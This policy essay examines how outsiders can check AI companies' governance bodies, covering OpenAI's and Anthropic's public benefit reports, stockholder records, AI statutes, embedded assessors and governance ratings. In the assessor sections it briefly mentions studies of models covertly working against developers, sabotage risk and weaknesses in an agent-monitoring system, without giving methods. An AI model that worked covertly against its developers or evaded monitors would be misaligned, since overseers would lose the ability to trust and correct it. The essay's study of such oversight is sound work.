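### OpenAI's duty to publish

OpenAI accepted a stronger duty in its restructuring agreements of October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that the business must publish "fully public reports" on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Under section 366 of Delaware's law alone, it would probably not have had to give its stockholders a statement until October 2027, and it could have kept that statement from everyone else. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also insist on the report, whereas section 366 sets no penalty for a late or empty statement.

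The duty is less demanding about content. OpenAI must demonstrate progress, so a report that covered only successes might comply. The business also writes the report, even though the nonprofit is supposed to oversee the business. Management would therefore decide how to describe any dispute it had with the SSC during the year.

OpenAI's restructuring closed in October 2025, so in September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain expected the company's first report soon. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December, or to have explained why not. On the coalition's reading, the report is more than a month late. OpenAI could reply that it can't report on a full year until the year is over, and listed companies also get time after the year ends to prepare their annual reports. The attorneys general could end the uncertainty by announcing the date they expect the report.

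When the OpenAI Foundation's annual report does appear, it may be mostly about charity. The coalition Not For Private Gain expects it to feature the Foundation's grants prominently, because OpenAI has been more willing to discuss the nonprofit's giving than the rest of its work. The Foundation has announced programs in life sciences, jobs, communities and resilience to AI, and the coalition praised several of the people hired to run them. But a full account of the grants would not show whether the nonprofit can stop a dangerous model.

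### Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promised in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) to publish a report every year, writing that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". Yearly publication goes well beyond Delaware's legal minimum. But Anthropic can stop publishing the reports unless its charter or bylaws require them.

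On the web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, the company lists five "pillars" against which it measures itself:

1. The technical problems of AI safety are solved.
2. AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law.
3. AI strengthens democracy and global stability.
4. AI expands prosperity and human flourishing.
5. AI's benefits are shared by everyone.

These are goals for the whole world. Amodei fairly acknowledged in the foreword that Anthropic directly controls only some of the outcomes, but this limited control makes it hard to tell how much credit or blame the company deserves in a given year. None of the pillars concerns how Anthropic governs itself, so the company could record progress on all five in a year when the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) never met.

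In the foreword, Anthropic reported that the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. It also reported that security teams had used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These examples are good evidence that Claude is useful, but weak evidence that Anthropic puts its mission first, because useful products and good publicity also help its business. The second example also shows why the choice of measure matters, since software users benefit only when somebody fixes the flaws.

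The trustees' closing commentary takes up two pages (17–18), after twelve pages of Anthropic's own assessment. Still, giving a governance body its own part of a public report is an advance. OpenAI does not appear to have published anything similar from the SSC.

Readers can judge this year's commentary, and each later one, by whether the trustees give specific answers to five questions:

- How often did they meet?
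- What information did Anthropic send them, and when?
- Did they disagree with management about anything?
- What did they vote on?
- Did management change any decision because of them?

Two or three answers with dates would be better evidence that the trust uses its authority than anything in Anthropic's stock-market filings. General praise for the company's progress would be almost useless as evidence, because an idle trust could easily write it. To show who controls the text, Anthropic could also state whether managers saw the commentary before publication and whether they asked for changes.

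### The eight topics

Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI a list of eight topics for its first report:

1. **Scope of "safety and security".** OpenAI should publish the contract language that determines what the SSC can approve.
2. **Use of the SSC's authority.** The coalition wants to know about the committee's part in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, any review of the Pentagon contract, and each delay or safeguard it required. It also wants the nonprofit board's written consent.
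3. **Resources.** OpenAI should give figures for the committee's money, staff and access to technology.
4. **News of incidents.** The report should cover how the committee heard about each incident and what it did in response.
5. **Dual loyalties.** Directors who sit on both boards should describe occasions when their duties conflicted and what they decided. OpenAI should also disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.
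6. **Stop and assist.** The coalition asks whether OpenAI still stands by its promise to help a safety-conscious rival that gets close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and how it has prepared to keep it.
7. **Effect of a share offering.** OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. It should confirm that the nonprofit's power over directors and the SSC's contractual rights would survive.
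8. **Independence of directors.** OpenAI should name the directors it considers independent, the standard it used, and the members of the committees that only independent directors may join.

The list would work for Anthropic with small changes. In the table below, the OpenAI column covers what was public by early December 2026. The Anthropic column covers the company's filings, policies and announcements, and disclosures by its lawyers and staff. That column leaves out the trustees' commentary, which could improve the results for topics 2, 3 and 4.

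| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope of the body's powers | Unanswered: the SSC's approval contract is private | Answered: the trust agreement, charter and safety policy are public |
| 2. Use of its authority | Partly answered: Kolter testified about two delays | Partly answered: the trust's choices of directors are public, but no votes on Risk Reports are |
| 3. Resources | Unanswered | Unanswered: there are no known figures for the trust's staff or budget |
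| 4. News of incidents | Partly answered: OpenAI was briefing the SSC by July 21, but it's unclear when it started | Partly answered: trustees can request information, but it's unclear when they heard about particular incidents |
| 5. Dual loyalties | Unanswered | Partly answered: trustees own no stock, but one left to become an executive |
| 6. Stop and assist | Unanswered: the promise is still online, without a plan | Not applicable: the promise is OpenAI's |
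| 7. Effect of a share offering | Unanswered | Answered: the filings describe voting rights after the offering |
| 8. Independence of directors | Unanswered: the committees' members are not public | Partly answered: some committee members are public, and the first proxy statement should add more |

Anthropic does much better than OpenAI, but mostly because it went public. The two companies are much closer on topics that securities law barely covers, such as the governance body's staff and its knowledge of incidents. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic on those topics with one good report, and it could publish most of the answers without anyone's permission.

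### Who chooses the measures

Critics object that PBCs can choose what counts as success. Experts cited in the Associated Press's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Ebrahim (2026), a professor at Tufts University, similarly says that OpenAI's board decides how to weigh the interests of different groups and which benefits and harms to report.

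An annual report's description of the mission can matter as much as its measures of progress. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when its actual mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. A report on the goal of building AGI would count every stronger model as progress, even though canceling GPT-6.1 Astra may have been one of the company's best decisions of the year for its actual mission. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. A report on progress towards the shorter mission could leave out safety without an obvious gap.

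The OpenAI Foundation's spending shows how a company can choose a flattering number. In March 2026, the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, a huge sum for a charity. That is about 0.5% of its stake in OpenAI, which the Not For Private Gain coalition valued at close to $200 billion. The coalition compared this with the 5% that US law requires private foundations to spend, which would be about $10 billion. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the Foundation isn't bound by that rule and shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. But a report that gave only the dollar figure would leave readers with a very different impression from one that also gave the percentage.

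Neither company seems to have publicly defended choosing its own measures, though Anthropic has argued for flexibility in how it gives money away. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company's new public benefit fund is a wholly owned company instead of a charity so that it can switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic thinks bold action may be needed if AI disrupts many people's jobs, and it can't know in advance what kind.

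This is a reasonable argument, but the flexibility makes the fund harder for outsiders to check. A US charity generally has to file a public tax return that lists its grants, while a company-owned fund does not. Anthropic promised that none of the fund's stock will pay for lobbying or political giving, and outsiders can check this only if Anthropic publishes where the money goes. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. An annual report could state how many times that has happened and whether the board added the shares.

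The case for flexibility in measuring benefits is stronger. Suppose an AI company had promised in 2023 to report each year how often its chatbot gave harmful answers. By 2026 that figure would not have covered the more serious danger of agents breaking into other organizations' computers. A company tied to old measures might also work on improving the numbers instead of dealing with new problems.

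However, this argument does not apply to most facts about governance. The number of times a committee met, or the number of days it waited to hear about an incident, will mean the same thing in 2030 as in 2026. Companies could therefore report on the same governance measures every year while they keep changing how they measure benefits.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". A company could report on this by listing the decisions in which it knowingly gave up revenue for its mission and roughly how much each one cost. It would have an incentive to exaggerate, since it could claim that it canceled any product for the sake of the mission. An entry would be more credible if the company had recorded the expected revenue before making the decision.

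### Making reports comparable

Not For Private Gain asked for specific numbers on the SSC's resources so that outsiders could track them over time. The same approach would work for most of a governance body's activity. The figures below are invented.

| Count | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings of the safety committee | 9 | 9 |
| Models reviewed | 6 | 11 |
| Reviews that led to a delay or restriction | 2 | 1 |
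| Median days between receiving test results and deciding | 12 | 4 |
| Requests for information | 31 | 14 |
| Requests refused | 1 | 0 |
| Staff who work only for the committee | 3 | 3 |
| Median days before the committee heard about an incident | 2 | 6 |

Judging by the figures, the committee was in decline by the second year. It had the same staff for nearly twice as many models, spent a third as much time on each and asked less than half as many questions. A reader with only the second year's report could not have noticed most of these changes. The company could still truthfully write that the committee had met regularly, reviewed a record number of models and received everything it asked for. The totals could come from the same records as the delay record, so they would take little extra work.

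Companies would have to define the figures they report the same way from year to year. If a company reports the number of people on its safety teams, a reorganization can hide a cut, or change the figure even though everyone keeps doing the same work. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years. A company that changes a definition should publish the figure under both the old and new definitions for at least one year, much as accountants restate earlier results.

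The report should also name the people responsible for each part. Daniela Amodei signed Anthropic's foreword, but it is more important to name the people who vouch for the figures. If committee members have to sign their part, a member who thinks it is misleading can refuse, and readers will notice the missing name.

The governance body should write its own statement and have the right to publish it even if management objects. Meta's Oversight Board used this freedom to criticize Facebook over its cross-check program. Management could add a reply but shouldn't be able to edit the statement. For OpenAI, a page from the Safety and Security Committee would be more useful than a long chapter by the business about how well the committee works. The committee's members might still avoid embarrassing the company, especially if they want to keep their seats. The statement should therefore answer the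 same questions every year, so that readers can easily notice when members avoid an awkward subject.

An outside firm could check the figures in a company's annual report. The company and the firm would agree on a list of tests, such as comparing the reported number of meetings with the minutes and the dates of incident reports with the original emails. The firm would publish what it found without giving an opinion on whether the company was well governed. This would be much cheaper than a full audit, and it would make it risky for the company to invent numbers. It would be less reliable at finding incidents that nobody had written down, and it could confirm that a committee met nine times but not whether anyone at those meetings challenged the chief executive.

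## Checks by stockholders, regulators, auditors and embedded assessors

A company that won't publish its safety committee's records can still show them in confidence to someone who reports a conclusion. The attorneys general oversee OpenAI partly this way. Stockholders, other regulators, auditors and researchers who work inside the companies can also see confidential records. Most of them study whether models are safe, and few have the job of checking whether a governance body can overrule management.

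### Stockholders and the Boeing records

Stockholders of a Delaware company can demand records to investigate possible wrongdoing. One share is enough, but if the company refuses, the stockholder must show a court some credible basis for the suspicion. Directors have a much broader right to inspect records.

The litigation over Boeing's 737 MAX is the best example of what stockholders can learn about a board. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Pension funds that owned Boeing stock used the inspection law to get more than 630,000 pages of records, then sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed. On the funds' account, which the court had to accept at that stage, the records showed that:

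- no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risks;
- safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and managers had no routine for reporting on it;
- when the board discussed the 737 MAX before the crashes, it mostly discussed production and sales;
- the board's first call about the first crash took place more than three weeks afterwards, and directors could choose whether to join.

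The records also contradicted Boeing's public account. Its lead director, David Calhoun, had told reporters that the board met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the plane. According to the complaint, the board did neither. The directors settled that November without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to governance changes that included an ombudsperson for employees.

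This route shows how a governance body uses its authority more directly than any other. Minutes and briefing papers can establish what a committee received, when it met and what it decided. If a full set of minutes doesn't mention a subject, a court can infer that the directors never discussed it.

Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. A stockholder must now describe the purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity", and can normally get only documents on a fixed list. The list includes board and committee minutes and materials given to directors in connection with actions they took. It leaves out most emails. A stockholder who wants more must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

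Under these rules, the Boeing funds could probably still have shown that the board's minutes rarely mentioned safety, but they would have struggled to get the chief executive's emails to directors. The new wording could also make a weak safety committee harder to expose, because if a committee only listens to briefings and takes no action, the company can argue that the briefing slides fall outside the list.

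Anyone who buys Anthropic's Class A stock can now use this law to ask for the minutes of its board's safety and risk committee. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body, so stockholders probably can't get its minutes. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is even harder to examine because it belongs to the nonprofit, which has no stockholders. Investors in OpenAI's business can demand its records, which might include what managers sent to the committee but not what the committee's members said to each other.

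### What the AI statutes cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying out its safety procedures, and how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. The law doesn't require a safety committee or a trust, and a company that has either doesn't have to explain who can overrule it.

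Two other parts of SB 53 may be more useful. One bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, except for honest and reasonable mistakes. If a framework required a committee to approve every release, a developer that skipped the committee and then claimed to have complied would be breaking the law. But only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic.

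SB 53 also requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously, and to pass the reports and the company's responses to officers and directors at least every quarter. Directors therefore have a right to this information under state law. At OpenAI, the SSC's chair should receive the same material, because the restructuring agreements entitle the chair to what the directors of the business regularly get. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the law doesn't guarantee them this information.

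New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements for published frameworks and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents to the state.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail on governance. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that sign the safety chapter agree to specify who oversees, manages and monitors the largest risks and who provides independent assurance. They must also give those people enough staff, money, computing power and information. An official could therefore ask OpenAI how many people help the SSC, a question that campaigners have been unable to answer. Each signatory sends its full framework to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

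In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to do so. Auditors will most likely check each developer against its own published framework. In that case, the audits will cover a governance body only as far as the framework gives it a role. Anthropic's safety policy requires the board and the trust to approve certain Risk Reports, so an auditor could check whether they voted. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 did not reflect the SSC's power to stop a release. An auditor who used that version could give the company a clean result without asking about the committee.

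### The White House Accord's deadlines

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

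The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on five with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
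| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance |

The first four concern models and technical controls. Only the last involves a governance body, and it is the weakest, since a company can "aim" to hold a meeting without holding one. Even if the meeting takes place, the committee will review the company's compliance without anyone reviewing the committee itself. Outsiders would still learn something if companies named the committee that met. OpenAI would have to choose between the SSC and a committee of the business, and it hasn't confirmed that the business has the independent committees its restructuring requires.

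Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), who heads an assessment firm, argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord's terms on independent assessment have a large loophole, and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the question is fair. A company could wait until December 30, hire a firm with little AI experience, and still meet the deadline.

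### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, the company announced agreements with four organizations, whose staff it calls embedded assessors (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Depending on the assessment, the assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible.

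| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, then its monitoring systems | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run |
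| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

All four are studying models and the systems that test or monitor those models. None is assigned to examine the SSC or the nonprofit's control of the business.

Embedded assessors also have less access than employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organizations seemed able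 to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

An employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to raise it through a process that notifies management. The dismissals at OpenAI make that even less likely. One of the three dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He and colleagues warned the SSC that fear and unclear rules would "weaken third-party accountability".

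The assessors can publish more freely than earlier testers could. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts under which testers needed the company's written approval before publishing anything, and the contract terms were confidential. As late as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about a new model (METR, 2026).

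Under the new terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. Transluce controls the text of its report but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the most capable model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype.

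Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's promise.

The procedure for settling disputes could reveal more about governance than the assessments themselves. Transluce first takes a disagreement over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and the SSC, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, including the parts OpenAI removes from the public version, which gives it a source of information that management does not control.

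Transluce has promised to report which access requests OpenAI approved and declined. If executives refused a request and the SSC then made them grant it, Transluce could report that the committee had overruled management. A refusal the committee let stand would be harder to interpret, because the committee might have agreed with the executives.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic has a comparable program with broader access. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues.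 Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and legal advice. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR had already exercised a similar freedom in March 2026, when it read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly assessed the company's redactions and its stated reasons for them (METR, 2026). This is a useful model for governance documents. For instance, a reviewer could read the minutes from a meeting of Anthropic's trust and confirm that the company had removed only the details of a security flaw.

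Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture in September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow the company's decisions on building and deploying models, and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. No other assessor's published role comes as close to examining a governance body's authority. If Anthropic counts the trust's vote on certain Risk Reports among its commitments, Accenture could check that the vote took place before the release. But Anthropic announced the work as testing models and their safeguards, and did not mention the trust.

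METR could also report on this vote. According to its list of updates, it published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, on October 20 and November 5. In such a review, METR could add one sentence stating whether the report needed the trust's approval and whether the trust had given it.

### Confidential or public checking

Confidential checking has advantages over publication. A reviewer can read whole documents, compare them with emails and ask the people involved what happened, while the public would get at most a redacted page. Confidentiality also protects information that attackers could use. When a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, they found several new weaknesses, and publishing the details before OpenAI fixed them would have been reckless. Committee members may also speak more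 freely, because a confidential reader should cause less of the conformity that publication caused at the US Federal Reserve.

The main weakness is that the company usually picks the reviewer and the subject. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to work to. Governance bodies are not among the subjects OpenAI has since assigned. A reviewer who wants to return next year also has a reason to avoid subjects the company dislikes.

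Payment from the company under review is a problem for some reviewers but not all. Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply the access and computing it needs (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). An unpaid reviewer can still lose access, which may matter more than a fee to an organization like METR.

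Findings can also stay private. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. This got several competitors to share sensitive information at once. The same method would work badly for governance, because a company whose committee had been bypassed could refuse to let that fact be published.

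These problems are a good reason to limit confidential checking to records that must stay confidential. The SSC's approval contract and the number of its meetings are safe to publish, and a reviewer's assurance about them would be a poor substitute for publishing them. A reviewer is most useful for confirming that a published record is complete, which the public can't do.

### A question for the auditor

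The companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December, and they could add one question about the committee or trust that is supposed to restrain management:

> In the past year, did management wait for the committee's decision on every action the committee had the power to stop, and comply whenever the committee decided against management's request?

The auditor would publish one of three answers:

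- **No.** Management went ahead at least once without a decision or against one.
- **Yes, and the committee decided against management at least once.** The auditor would give the number of times.
- **Yes, but the committee never decided against management.**

The third answer distinguishes an idle committee from one that has won an argument, but it doesn't prove that the idle committee is weak.

The auditor should start from the company's own records of releases, training runs and internal tests, and look for a committee decision on each one the committee could have stopped. An auditor who started from the committee's minutes would miss anything that managers never sent to the committee. The auditor would also have to publish the definition of what the committee can stop. At OpenAI, that definition would settle whether the decision to resume cybersecurity tests in July 2026 needed the SSC's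 approval.

The committee shouldn't choose the auditor, because its members would look bad if the auditor found that the company hadn't obeyed them. At OpenAI, the attorneys general could choose the auditor and the business could pay. The contract should let the auditor publish its finding without the company's approval. The company ought to find this easy to accept, because one sentence on whether it obeyed the committee contains no trade secrets.

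## Governance ratings and AI company scorecards

Raters score or grade a company mostly from what it has published, such as its charter, proxy statement and safety policies, whereas auditors and embedded assessors can read its private records. Ratings save readers time, and a bad one may embarrass a company into changing. But when finance and law researchers tested governance scores on thousands of listed companies, many of the scores were inaccurate or poor at predicting trouble.

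### Scores based on shareholder rights

*Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2003) scored about 1,500 large US companies on 24 provisions that affect the balance of power between shareholders and management. A company got one point for each provision that weakened shareholders, such as staggered terms for directors. Companies with five points or fewer formed a "Democracy Portfolio" and those with fourteen or more a "Dictatorship Portfolio".

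An investor who bought the companies with the strongest shareholder rights and bet against those with the weakest would have earned 8.5% a year from September 1990 to December 1999, after adjusting for standard investment risks. Companies with stronger shareholder rights also had higher profits and were worth more relative to their assets. The results do not establish that shareholder rights caused these differences, because companies had chosen their own provisions. Other differences between the companies explained up to a third of the gap in performance.

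The scoring was easy to reproduce but crude. A company that required a supermajority for certain votes got one point whether the threshold was 51% or 100%. A similar index of trusts would ignore the size of the stockholder majority needed to override the trustees. The researchers also left out companies with dual-class stock because their voting arrangements varied too much to compare. The same rule would exclude Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic.

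Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, looked for the provisions that mattered most. They chose six, mainly because institutional investors had consistently opposed them in shareholder votes:

- staggered boards;
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws;
- supermajority requirements for mergers;
- supermajority requirements for charter amendments;
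- poison pills, which make a hostile takeover very expensive;
- golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs after a takeover.

Buying shares in companies with none of these six provisions and shorting those with five or six would have earned about 7% a year from 1990 to 2003. The other eighteen provisions had no detectable link to lower returns or lower company value. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell therefore criticized the "kitchen sink" approach of commercial raters, one of which counted more than 600 provisions. A company could improve such a rating with trivial changes and use the better score to avoid the few changes that mattered. An AI company could similarly improve its score by publishing a dozen policies while withholding a clause that lets management overrule its safety committee.

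The link with stock returns later disappeared. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2010), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, found that neither index predicted abnormal returns from 2000 to 2008. They attributed this to learning by investors and analysts. Good earnings at well-governed companies tended to surprise both groups until about 2001, but not afterwards. Companies with worse scores still had lower values and weaker operating performance, but investors could no longer profit from the indexes because share prices already reflected the difference.

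CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Matters in Governance?* (2017) presents research that disputes the view that more power for shareholders means better governance. The research also disputes the studies behind that view, including those that used the six-provision index. This disagreement is especially relevant to AI companies. Anthropic's trust is designed to take power away from shareholders, so the company would score lower on an index of shareholder rights for a feature that a safety campaigner might reward.

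### Errors in the underlying data

Both indexes relied on a data provider, the Investor Responsibility Research Center, for summaries of companies' governing documents. In *Cleaning Corporate Governance*, Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues (2021) collected the original charters of almost 3,000 companies and used them and state laws to check 17 of the 24 provisions. On average, the provider's entry for a provision was wrong at least 20% of the time.

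They then corrected the 24-provision index, changing an entry only if the charter and state law made it impossible. Even by this cautious standard, a company's total score was wrong 83% of the time. The error rate rose from 74% in 1990 to 89% in 2006. Totals are wrong much more often than single provisions because one mistake is enough to make a total wrong.

One of the worst entries concerned clauses that protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. The provider's data listed only 27% of companies as having this protection in 2006, but about 85% had it in their charters. The researchers suspected that people with little legal training had missed the clauses as the wording became more technical.

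With the corrected scores, about a quarter of the 1990s return premium disappeared. The researchers could match only about 42% of the original observations to a charter, so the full effect could be larger. In *Cleaning Corporate Governance*, a blog post about the project, Talley (2021) wrote that they had not yet rechecked the six-provision index because it depends more on bylaws.

These errors went unnoticed for years partly because the original documents were hard to get. Frankenreiter, Hwang and their colleagues estimated that Delaware would have charged at least $442,645 for the charters of the 1,568 Delaware-incorporated companies in their collection, so they used the SEC's free database instead. Someone rating a handful of AI companies could buy the current charters for a few hundred dollars. But access to records doesn't prevent errors if nobody checks them, as happened when the Future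 of Life Institute got xAI's legal status wrong.

### How well commercial ratings predict trouble

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises investors on how to vote, also sells one of the best-known commercial governance scores. According to ISS STOXX's *Governance QualityScore*, the current version draws on more than 300 factors, of which up to 209 apply to any one company. The factors fall into four categories: board structure, pay, shareholder rights, and audit and risk oversight. ISS uses only disclosed information, and companies can check their own data and ask for corrections. It scores each company relative to others in its region, from 1 for the best tenth to 10 for the worst, so a company's score can improve just because the others got worse.

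In October 2025, ISS STOXX (2025) announced new factors on AI, which cover whether the board supervises AI, whether any directors have AI expertise, and whether the company discloses its policies on using AI. These factors are sensible for judging a bank that is introducing chatbots but less useful for judging a company that builds advanced models, because that company's board could do well on all three without the power or the information to stop a release.

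Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010), in *Rating the ratings*, examined whether commercial ratings gave shareholders useful information and concluded that they did not. In the 2008 working version, Daines and colleagues took four companies' ratings from the end of 2005 and compared them with five later outcomes: accounting restatements, class-action lawsuits, operating performance, company value relative to assets, and risk-adjusted stock returns. The last column of the table comes from Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings?*

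| Rater | US companies rated | Outcomes linked to the rating, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Integrity | 6,714 | 4 |
| ISS | 5,059 | 0 |
| The Corporate Library | 1,906 | 2 |
| GovernanceMetrics International | 1,565 | 2 |

Even where a link existed, it was very small. Of 1,489 companies, 108 restated their accounts, and a model based on ordinary financial data correctly flagged 11 of them. Adding the GovernanceMetrics rating raised that number to 28, but also increased false alarms from 87 to 212. The model with the rating classified about 80% of companies correctly, whereas predicting that no company would restate would have been correct for about 93%. An investor who badly wants to avoid a scandal might accept the extra false alarms, but the rating fell far short of what the raters promised in their marketing.

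The ratings were also mostly weakly correlated with one another. The ISS and GovernanceMetrics ratings had a correlation of 0.48, but no other pair's was above 0.08. Either the raters meant different things by good governance or they measured it badly. ISS's ratings had no clear relationship even with its own voting advice. Companies still cared about the ratings. In a survey that Daines and colleagues cite, directors ranked ISS third among the groups that influenced their boards, behind institutional investors and analysts.

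The Corporate Library defended itself in The D&O Diary's *Governance ratings how good are they* (2008) by pointing out that the study had found its ratings could predict restatements and operating performance to a statistically significant degree. Statistical significance doesn't answer the complaint that the effects were too small to be useful. Guest and Nerino (2019) provide better evidence for the raters. They found that share prices fell by 1.14% over the three days around an ISS downgrade, and argued that the ratings gave investors independent information about governance. Both findings could be right, since a change in a rating may be informative even if its level predicts little.

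### Grades for AI companies

The most prominent scorecard for AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The governance and accountability domain has four indicators, and the information sharing domain has ten. Five of the companies also completed the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

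| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Completed the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | No |

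Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count towards a domain's grade, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. Because the institute kept individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers behind a B broadly agreed. The overall scores are close to a plain average of the six domains, so governance probably counts for about a sixth of the total.

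The governance grade in the institute's 2025 edition also combined companies' legal structure with their treatment of whistleblowers. Both matter, but a company could raise its grade by improving its whistleblowing policy while its safety committee remained powerless.

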